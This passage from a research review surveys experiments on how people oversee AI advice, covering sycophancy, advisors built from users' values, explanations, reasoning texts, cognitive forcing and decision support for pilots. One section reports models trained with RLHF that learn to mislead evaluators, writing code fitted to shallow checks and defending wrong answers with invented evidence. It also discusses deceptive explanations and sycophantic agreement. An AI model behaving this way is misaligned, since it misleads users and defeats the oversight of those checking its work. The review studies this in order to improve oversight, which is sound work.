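Participants had little time to become familiar with the AI, since a typical session lasted 15 to 25 minutes. In most of these experiments, they also did not find out whether their decisions with the AI were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback during training but not during the test. Someone who works with the same tool for a year may learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong, and then even a familiar explanation might not reassure her. Or she may stop reading explanations, as clinicians do with many alerts.

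Most participants were crowd workers with nothing at stake beyond modest pay. The effect of the 50-cent bonus shows that stakes can matter, so the share of errors these workers missed is not a reliable estimate for nurses or pilots. Spitzer and colleagues' birdwatchers had relevant knowledge and interest in the task, but they too faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The effect of an explanation's format may carry over to other settings better than the error rates do, because professionals also have limited time and find some reasons easier to check than others.

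The last column of the table matters most for fit. Only Spitzer and colleagues recorded what people thought about each case before they saw the advice. In the other experiments, it is unclear whether the AI introduced an error or confirmed one that people had already made. The difference matters because an explanation that stops people from giving up a right answer may not help those who started with a wrong one.

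## Language-model assistants that share their users' answers or reasons

People often tell a chatbot about their plans, opinions and preferences before asking it for advice. The chatbot can then agree with a user's conclusion, argue from the user's values, or do both. Researchers can have a language model write advice for each combination, which lets them vary whether the advice matches the user's answer separately from whether it matches the user's reasons.

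### Advisors built from a person's values

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built three AI advisors for each of 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set one value against another. In one, a person has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work, so care for others competes with achievement. If a participant scored higher on care for others, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision her values favoured. She would have seen this advice:

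| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | go to the party | being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Decision-aligned | go to the party | turning up shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
| Reason-aligned | stay home and prepare | a caring friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself |

After reading the three replies side by side, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-aligned advisor 40 percent of the time, the fully aligned one 31 percent and the decision-aligned one 29 percent. The reason-aligned advisor's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to hear an alternative, and may prefer an alternative that appeals to their own values.

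A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an advisor who recommended what they would do themselves. Two of the three advisors always recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, though for different reasons, and the third recommended the other option. If the questionnaire predicted participants' decisions 60 percent of the time, the first two advisors would each be chosen 30 percent of the time and the third 40 percent, which almost exactly matches the observed shares.

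Park and colleagues acknowledge that a person's measured values may not match the decision she would make, and they did not ask participants for their decisions. The 40 percent could therefore reflect a preference for an advisor that gives the participant's own answer as easily as a preference for being challenged. A fourth advisor that recommended the other option for the other reason would have helped separate the two explanations.

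In the next part, participants considered six new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. For each, they chose which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also decided whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends who had asked for advice. They could now refuse all three advisors, and they did not see how any of them would handle the task.

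Compared with the first part, preference among those who picked an advisor shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the reason-aligned towards the fully aligned advisor. No advisor was significantly ahead in the new tasks, so the main change was that the reason-aligned advisor lost its lead. That would also happen if participants had originally chosen advisors by their recommendations, which they no longer had.

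Participants refused every advisor 12 percent of the time when choosing one to consult, 27 percent when choosing one to draft, and 38 percent when choosing one to act on their behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are the most comparable because they cover the same six tasks. People with a stronger preference between the competing values refused more often, at least for consulting and drafting. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused 41 percent of offers to draft, compared with 16 percent for the third with the weakest. An advisor that matched a participant's values was therefore not enough to make them willing to hand over a task.

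All of these choices were hypothetical, and the dilemmas had no right answers. The experiment measured which advisor people preferred, but could not measure how accurate their decisions were or how well they could detect errors. Someone who prefers an advisor that challenges her may still overlook a mistake in its argument.

### Errors in answers that fit the user's preferences

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers that matched what users had just asked for. Their 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but users could install it themselves or have someone else do it.

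For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the three preferences and then followed their replies. The other half got an answer immediately, based on randomly chosen preferences. Each participant saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. In one, the assistant recommended self-installation, as the user had asked, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so users could find the error by comparing them with the answer.

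| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers in which the user named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in naming errors. The acceptance rates give a d' of 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, so people told the two kinds of answer apart about equally well. Their threshold for accepting an answer changed more. It fell, so they accepted more answers of both kinds. Some of the additional acceptances were a benefit, because a user had good reason to ask for changes to an answer that ignored her preferences, even if it broke no requirement.

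The comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative. The planted error was sometimes in a part the assistant had asked about and sometimes in the part it had not asked about. Across participants, each error appeared equally often in both. When the error was in a part they had discussed, users accepted 60 percent of the answers and named the error in 23 percent. When it was elsewhere, they accepted 43 percent and named the error in 37 percent. For example, a user was less likely to point out that the lock would arrive too late if the assistant had visibly respected her wish to install it herself.

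Zheng and colleagues cannot tell whether the conversation or the tailored answer caused this. A user who has discussed installation may consider the matter settled, or she may read less critically because the paragraph contains her own choice. Researchers could separate these effects by asking participants the questions and then ignoring some participants' replies.

Users also kept the faulty paragraph in 24 percent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error, so the acceptance rate somewhat overstates how many errors went unnoticed. Errors that are harder to check can easily be missed. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources.

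Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied with it, and saw less need to double-check its answers. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's.

### Agreement as a sign of quality

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study did not learn during the tasks whether an answer was right, and people who get advice outside the laboratory often don't find out either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that the outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear, while some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. In its first experiment, participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. Users who never learn the correct answers have to judge an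 assistant in some other way, such as by how often it agrees with them.

An experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) independently varied how often advisors agreed with participants and how often the advisors were right. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, although accuracy still affected how much the advice changed their confidence in their answers. Agreement still mattered when participants received feedback on the advisors' performance.

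Users can reasonably judge an advisor's accuracy by how often it agrees with them, up to a point. Suppose a user choosing between two options is right 95 percent of the time when she feels sure and 60 percent when she doesn't. If errors are independent, an advisor with 90 percent accuracy will agree with her in 86 percent of the cases she feels sure about, and an advisor with 60 percent accuracy will agree in 59 percent. In the cases she is unsure about, the two advisors will agree with her 58 and 52 percent of the time, which hardly distinguishes them. She can therefore learn something about an advisor from agreement if she gives more weight to the cases in which she is confident.

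The 2018 experiment also compared participants with computer models of how trust develops. A model that weighted agreement by confidence could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, but a model that relied on consensus alone could barely do so. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that agreement with an algorithm raises reliance most in cases that are hard to predict. If that is right, agreement has the largest effect on reliance in the cases where it is least informative.

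Weighting agreement by confidence does not help with mistakes the user is sure about. An assistant that shares such a mistake will seem especially reliable to her, and one that corrects it will seem incompetent. If she chooses between several assistants by how much they agree with her, she may end up with the one least able to correct her.

### Machines that make human mistakes

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, kept accuracy equal and varied which cases an advisor got wrong. They ran experiments with 901 people on three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and predicting whether a speed dater wanted to meet their date again.

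The researchers first had about 100 people answer 50 cases for each task, to find out which ones most people got wrong. They then built artificial advisors by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. One kind was wrong on the cases people found hardest, another on the cases people found easiest, and a third at random. Participants answered 25 cases with feedback to learn about their advisor, then another 25 without feedback. They always gave their own answer before seeing the advice.

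People considered the human-like advisor more useful, accurate and predictable, although it was no more accurate than the others. When an advisor disagreed with them, they were also more likely to switch to its answer if its errors were human-like.

This could be a bias towards familiar mistakes, but it could also be good judgement. In the earlier example, the user is wrong in 20 percent of cases and the assistant in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the assistant is right in 69 percent of their disagreements. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is right in 86 percent. An assistant that shares many of its user's mistakes contradicts her less often, but she has more reason to listen when it does. Participants could have learned this from the feedback.

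The human-like advisor nevertheless had less influence overall, because it contradicted people less often. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy improved slightly more with the dissimilar advisor, even though people resisted more of its advice. The potential gain was also larger, because a dissimilar advisor is right in more of the cases its user gets wrong, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people using dissimilar advisors fell much further short of what was possible.

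A dissimilar advisor's errors should also be easier to catch, since they occur in cases that most people answer correctly on their own. People could therefore be worse at catching the human-like advisor's errors, even though they rate it favourably for accuracy and predictability.

### Assistants that endorse the user's view

These artificial advisors gave everyone the same answer, but a language model may change its answer to suit the user, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the causes of over-reliance, because an overly agreeable model can reinforce users' beliefs and discourage them from evaluating its answers critically. Park and colleagues cite two studies in which people favoured AI responses that agreed with their views. One is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng and colleagues.

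Sycophancy creates shared errors even when the assistant would have answered correctly on its own. Suppose the assistant with 90 percent accuracy adopts its user's stated answer in half of all cases and otherwise answers independently. The two then agree in 87 percent of cases instead of 74, and 12.6 percent of their shared answers are wrong, up from 2.7 percent. The assistant also contradicts only half as many of the user's mistakes. She would have received its independent answer if she had asked without revealing her own view.

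Developers may encourage sycophancy without intending to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This improves the answers as long as people approve of correct ones. But raters are often short of time, and earlier research found that they approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. The second model can learn to rate such answers highly too, and training then rewards answers that convince the reader, whether or not they are correct.

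Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people who check a model's work. They trained small language models, with seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, the researchers tried both ratings of similar answers and general preferences between chatbots as sources of approval.

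| | Questions, ratings of similar answers | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. Evaluators were choosing between two answers, and in the first column their accuracy fell from slightly better than chance to worse than chance. They also became more confident when they wrongly approved an answer.

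In a pilot of the programming task, the students typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the students' tests. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Training had fitted the programs to the way the students checked them, leaving the errors that those checks would miss. On the reading task, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

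These figures may not apply to current assistants, which are far more capable than the models Wen and colleagues trained. In the programming task, the researchers also chose a reward that imitated superficial checking. Evaluators with more time or more thorough testing tools might have caught more of the errors.

A later experiment confirms that explanations for false claims can be persuasive, though here the researchers had them written to deceive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate the truth of 20 statements, see an AI's assessment, and revise their ratings if they wished. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and more persuasive than a false verdict without an explanation. Honest explanations may have changed ratings less partly because people who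 already hold a correct belief have little room to move towards it. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less credible, so participants could use the quality of an argument as a clue.

Both experiments show that an assistant can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Agreeing with the user is only one way this can happen, and neither experiment varied whether the explanations matched what readers already thought.

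### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, so users may assume they can see how the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier step influenced a later one. They determined the correct answers by measuring how the later step would have differed if an earlier one had been different.

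Readers identified the right step 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on questions where readers largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42 percent of the time. Random mistakes would not have produced so much agreement, so readers probably shared expectations about how the steps of an argument connect that did not match the model's computation.

A reasoning text can thus create a false impression of a process match. Suppose a model lists a patient's fever, recent travel and blood count before it suggests malaria. A doctor who would have relied on the travel history may assume that the model did too, though it might have suggested malaria without that line. If the travel history turns out to be wrong, she may mistakenly expect the model's answer to change. Levy and colleagues recommend treating such texts as something to investigate, not as a reliable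 account of what the model did.

The text can still help her check the answer. If it states that the patient visited Ghana when he has never left Europe, she has found a false statement, whether or not it affected the diagnosis. But she may be less inclined to check if she agrees with the conclusion. Park and colleagues cite their own earlier study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2026), as evidence that people who agree with an AI's judgement can scrutinise its reasoning less.

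### Knowing how an assistant works and how it fails

Explaining the system to users might help them avoid these mistaken inferences. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use an assistant, and half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated suggestions and how the user's text and instructions affected them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers made sure that two of every five contained a grammatical or spelling error.

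The longer video improved viewers' understanding of the system, but their letters contained more errors per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, though this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how much control they felt they had.

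Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the system seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much, but the evidence for this is thin. The analysis of accepted errors was exploratory, and the share of accepted suggestions that contained an error did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.084). Only 42 percent of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the others. Adjusting for native language did not explain the result, but its influence could easily go undetected in a study of this size. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with errors in 11 percent of the suggestions accepted after the longer video and 22 percent of those accepted after the shorter one.

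The video may not have helped because of what it covered. It explained how the assistant produced its suggestions, but its outline did not cover how often these would be wrong or what kinds of mistakes to expect. It also mentioned that the system filtered suggestions before displaying them, which some viewers may have taken to mean that it removed bad ones. Participants in both groups noticed errors as they wrote, so they knew the assistant could be wrong. Knowing how a language model continues a sentence does not make it easier to spot a verb in the wrong form.

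In other settings, understanding how a system works does improve oversight. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. This understanding helps because it lets drivers predict when the system will fail. A driver who knows that the sensor may miss a stationary car can get ready to brake as she approaches a queue, even if the system controls speed quite differently from the way she does.

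A correct mental model of an assistant's failures is therefore different from a match between the assistant and its user. Suppose a language model gets ten of every 100 answers wrong, and eight of those errors are in the 20 answers that involve dates. A user who knows this can check those 20 answers and, if her checks are reliable, find eight errors, whereas she would find two on average by checking 20 answers at random. She can do this even if her own answers, reasons and methods differ from the model's.

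Mirroring the user would not show her where an assistant fails, and it might make this harder to learn. She has to see the assistant fail, and she will notice fewer failures if its errors look like her own answers. Feedback from another source can make up for this. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments, participants learned after each of the first 25 cases whether the advisor had been right, including when they had made the same mistake.

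Rismani and colleagues note that developers keep updating and retraining their systems, so what a user learns about one version's weaknesses may not be true of the next. If an update fixed the problem with dates but introduced one with currency conversions, the user would keep checking the 20 answers that no longer needed it.

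## Designs that keep the user's judgement independent

Users who don't know where an assistant is likely to fail can still catch some of its mistakes if they work on the decision themselves before seeing its answer. Several research groups have designed software around this idea. The software fits the way people work, for example by helping them compare options or prepare for an emergency, but leaves the conclusion to them.

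### Criticising the user's answer

A *critiquing system*, or critic, comments on a user's partial or finished solution to a problem. In an introduction to these systems, the Canadian defence research centre DRDC Valcartier recommends them for open-ended work, where designers can't give the software complete knowledge, and for users who want to make the decision themselves. A critic can work with limited knowledge because it can detect a flaw without being able to solve the whole problem.

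Philip Smith, who helped run the experiment in which pilots accepted a poor route between thunderstorms, also worked on a critic for blood banks. Before a transfusion, medical technologists must identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donated red cells. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who used the critic with others who had no decision support in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. Across four cases, those with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often.

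This result concerns the technologists' own errors. It does not show whether they would notice if the critic were wrong, or whether a program that simply recommended a diagnosis would have worked as well. The misdiagnosis rate also doesn't measure how much time the critique took or whether the technologists liked it.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* addresses the problem of a critic's limited knowledge by comparing alternative designs for antibody software. Suppose technologists make 20 errors in 100 cases, and a critic recognises the 16 most common ones. If they correct everything it flags, four unusual errors remain. A technologist might have caught one of the four on a second look, but she may skip that look if she assumes that a case without comments is correct. She still makes far fewer errors with the critic than without it, but she gets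 no warning of the ones that remain.

### Delaying or withholding advice

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing and traces it to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

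In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another, for example the carrots instead of the rice. Participants could find these errors by comparing the list with the photograph.

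In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove with each of these designs, with immediate advice, and with no AI. The last row is an estimate based on the other two.

| | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
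|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. It seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Because most of the advice was right, these effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

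With forcing, people became more suspicious of the advice but also somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when the advice appeared immediately. Combined with the estimates in the last row, these figures give a d', the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it.

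Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though not significantly, and still preferred them to having no AI. Those who rated the AI higher on trust and preference tended to do worse when it was wrong.

The benefit also depended on the user. Forcing helped people find the right ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed demanding thinking. But when the AI was wrong, only those who enjoyed such thinking became significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement.

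The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. But when users answer first, the AI can't have influenced their answer, so agreement between the two is better evidence that the answer is right.

Answering first can also anchor users to their own answers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. But in another study it cites, people who answered first were 65 percent more likely to revise their answers than those who saw the AI's answer first, and accuracy did not differ significantly. If the AI makes the same mistake as the user, having answered first may only make her more confident in it.

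### Evidence for each option

The software can also leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, also called hypothesis-driven support. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to examine. She picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, asks for the evidence for and against it, then moves on to another. Miller intends this to match how people make decisions, whatever conclusion they reach.

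Le and colleagues tested part of this proposal with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price range. For a feature *x* and a hypothesis *h*, the weight of evidence is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 40 percent of low-priced houses are over 60 years old, compared with 10 percent of all others. That age then counts in favour of "low", with a weight of log 4, or about 1.39. A negative weight counts against a price range. If the three price ranges are equally common, the software predicts the one with the highest total weight.

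One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges. The prediction was wrong for six of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
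| d' calculated from these averages | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with incorrect predictions by about 20 percentage points in both groups. But people who saw only the evidence for one unnamed price range also agreed much less with correct predictions. Many ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which price range it supported. People who saw the evidence on all three ranges were better at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones, and they took no longer.

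They still agreed with fewer of the right predictions than people who saw the prediction. At these rates, showing predictions would lead to more appropriate decisions overall if the predictions were right more than about 76 percent of the time, unless accepting a wrong prediction did more harm than rejecting a right one.

Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high", but "high" was correct. Everyone who saw this evidence in a follow-up experiment chose "medium". A person who adds up the evidence accurately will reach the model's hidden prediction, even when it is wrong. To do better, she has to know something the model doesn't or give less weight to a feature she considers unimportant.

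In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no benefit from such evidence. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person earned more, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

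The average score was 0.230 for people who could open the evidence by clicking a button, 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, and 0.200 for those without AI. Scores did not differ significantly among the five groups. People who could open the evidence took about 52 seconds per estimate, significantly longer than the 41 seconds taken by those who saw only a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task. Kornowicz did not separately report how people handled the AI's errors, so his results don't establish whether the evidence improved error detection.

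The two experiments also tested different versions of the proposal. Le and colleagues showed all the evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz showed it only when people asked for it, as Miller recommends. Only 63 percent of Kornowicz's participants opened it for every estimate, perhaps because the others did not think checking was worth the effort. Kornowicz's task also had only two possible outcomes, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. The proposal may be more useful when there are many options, as in medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz notes that its developers had not yet tested it with users.

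### Helping pilots plan a diversion

During normal flight, pilots prepare for emergencies by keeping track of the weather and of airports where they could land. In a simulator study with 32 professional pilots, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested software that supports this preparation. Throughout the flight, the software showed a table of nearby airports and highlighted possible problems, such as a strong crosswind. When an emergency began, it adjusted the highlights but did not recommend an airport.

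Eight pilots used this *continuous support*. Another eight used a version that recommended up to three airports once an emergency began, eight had both, and eight had only a table without AI. The researchers told all the pilots that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table.

In one scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the software sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. In another, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would divert there too.

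| | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Paris after the engine failure | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average time saved on that decision, compared with no AI | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations significantly increased the number of pilots who overlooked traffic at Hanover, compared with no AI. Continuous support seemed to do less harm, but the groups were small. If the type of support made no difference, a gap as large as the one between six and three pilots would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had set the recommendations aside and considered the options themselves.

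Highlights in continuous support can also steer a decision, much as a recommendation can. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots knew that the Berlin runway was safe but found the red hard to ignore.

Preparation helped most in the scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Pilots decided 82 seconds faster on average with both kinds of support than with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). Many had already planned to use Casablanca in an urgent case, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. But they had made that plan with the same software, so the confirmation was not independent. Preparation helped less in the Hamburg scenario because pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing.

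Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations, similar to the adjustable separation margins proposed for air traffic controllers. A few relaxed the criteria so the software would recommend the airport they already preferred. Those who succeeded took the result as confirmation, although they had produced the match themselves. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his preferred airport and thought further about his decision.

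All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle but were divided over recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Several suggested the software show its recommendation only after they had decided. One compared this to working with a first officer, who tends to agree if the captain states a preference first.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

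The designs so far treat every user the same way, but a user who trusts the assistant too much needs different help from one who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the explanation according to the user's current trust. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

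Some participants were laypeople choosing between two answers to science questions, and others were doctors choosing among four diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

When a user's trust fell below 5, the adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Under-reliance fell by 13 to 31 percent when trust was low, and over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent when trust was high. The sum of the two rates also fell, so people did not just become more or less willing to accept advice. Showing the same explanations every time was less effective and sometimes made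 decisions worse.

Some of the improvement may have come from slowing people down. Those who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In a separate test with the science questions, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low. The reported results cover reliance and accuracy but not whether users liked these interruptions.

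Srinivasan and Thomason then tested adaptive explanations with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The model answered each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. When the user's trust was high, the software also showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, and over-reliance at those moments fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent. When trust was low, users saw reasons supporting the recommendation, and under-reliance at those moments fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent.

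These rates cover only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the model's. There were two options, so the counter-explanation argued for the answer the user had already chosen. This is close to a *contrastive explanation*, an explanation of why one option is better than another. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose using contrastive explanations to show clinicians what to consider instead of telling them what to do.

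If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the method has no opposing argument to show the user as a counter-explanation. The measurements also leave out cases where the user initially agreed with the model, so they don't show whether counter-explanations help users notice mistakes they share with it.

A real assistant would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from previous interactions, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' ratings, and none of their methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The user could report her trust directly, but she would have to keep doing so as it changed. High trust may also be justified if the assistant is much more accurate than she is.

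### One wrong recommendation in three designs

The Hamburg scenario can show when different designs give a pilot a chance to notice a mistake. Suppose three versions of the software all ignore traffic and therefore favour Hanover.

The first version recommends Hanover and explains that it is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections for the passengers. Both reasons are true, and the pilot would give them herself. She can notice the mistake only while she reads the recommendation, and nothing in it leads her to think about traffic.

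In the second version, she enters her choice before the software recommends anything. She has to compare the airports herself, which gives her a first chance to realise where the other flights will go. If she enters Berlin, the software recommends Hanover instead because of its better ground connections and Berlin's slightly wet runway. This gives her a second chance, because she can judge whether these differences matter and may notice that traffic is not among them. If she enters Hanover, the software has no difference to explain and confirms her mistake.

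The third version, a critic, also asks her to choose first. If she enters Berlin, it may warn her about the wet runway, but it doesn't recommend Hanover. If she enters Hanover, it warns her only if the designers included a rule about congestion after an airport closes. Without that rule, she sees no warning and may take this as approval.

The first step, choosing without a recommendation, has the most direct experimental support. Six of the eight pilots who saw AI recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues' results also support delaying or withholding advice, though they do not isolate the effect of answering first.

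The evidence for the other steps is less direct. Srinivasan and Thomason's test with a language model suggests that an argument for the user's own choice can help her resist wrong advice, but the test did not include advice that repeated her mistake. Guerlain and colleagues' experiment supports critiquing as a whole but does not show what happens when a critic misses an error. Some evidence suggests that users may treat a lack of comment as approval. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few pilots felt more confident in an airport they had already chosen when the software had not highlighted any problems there.
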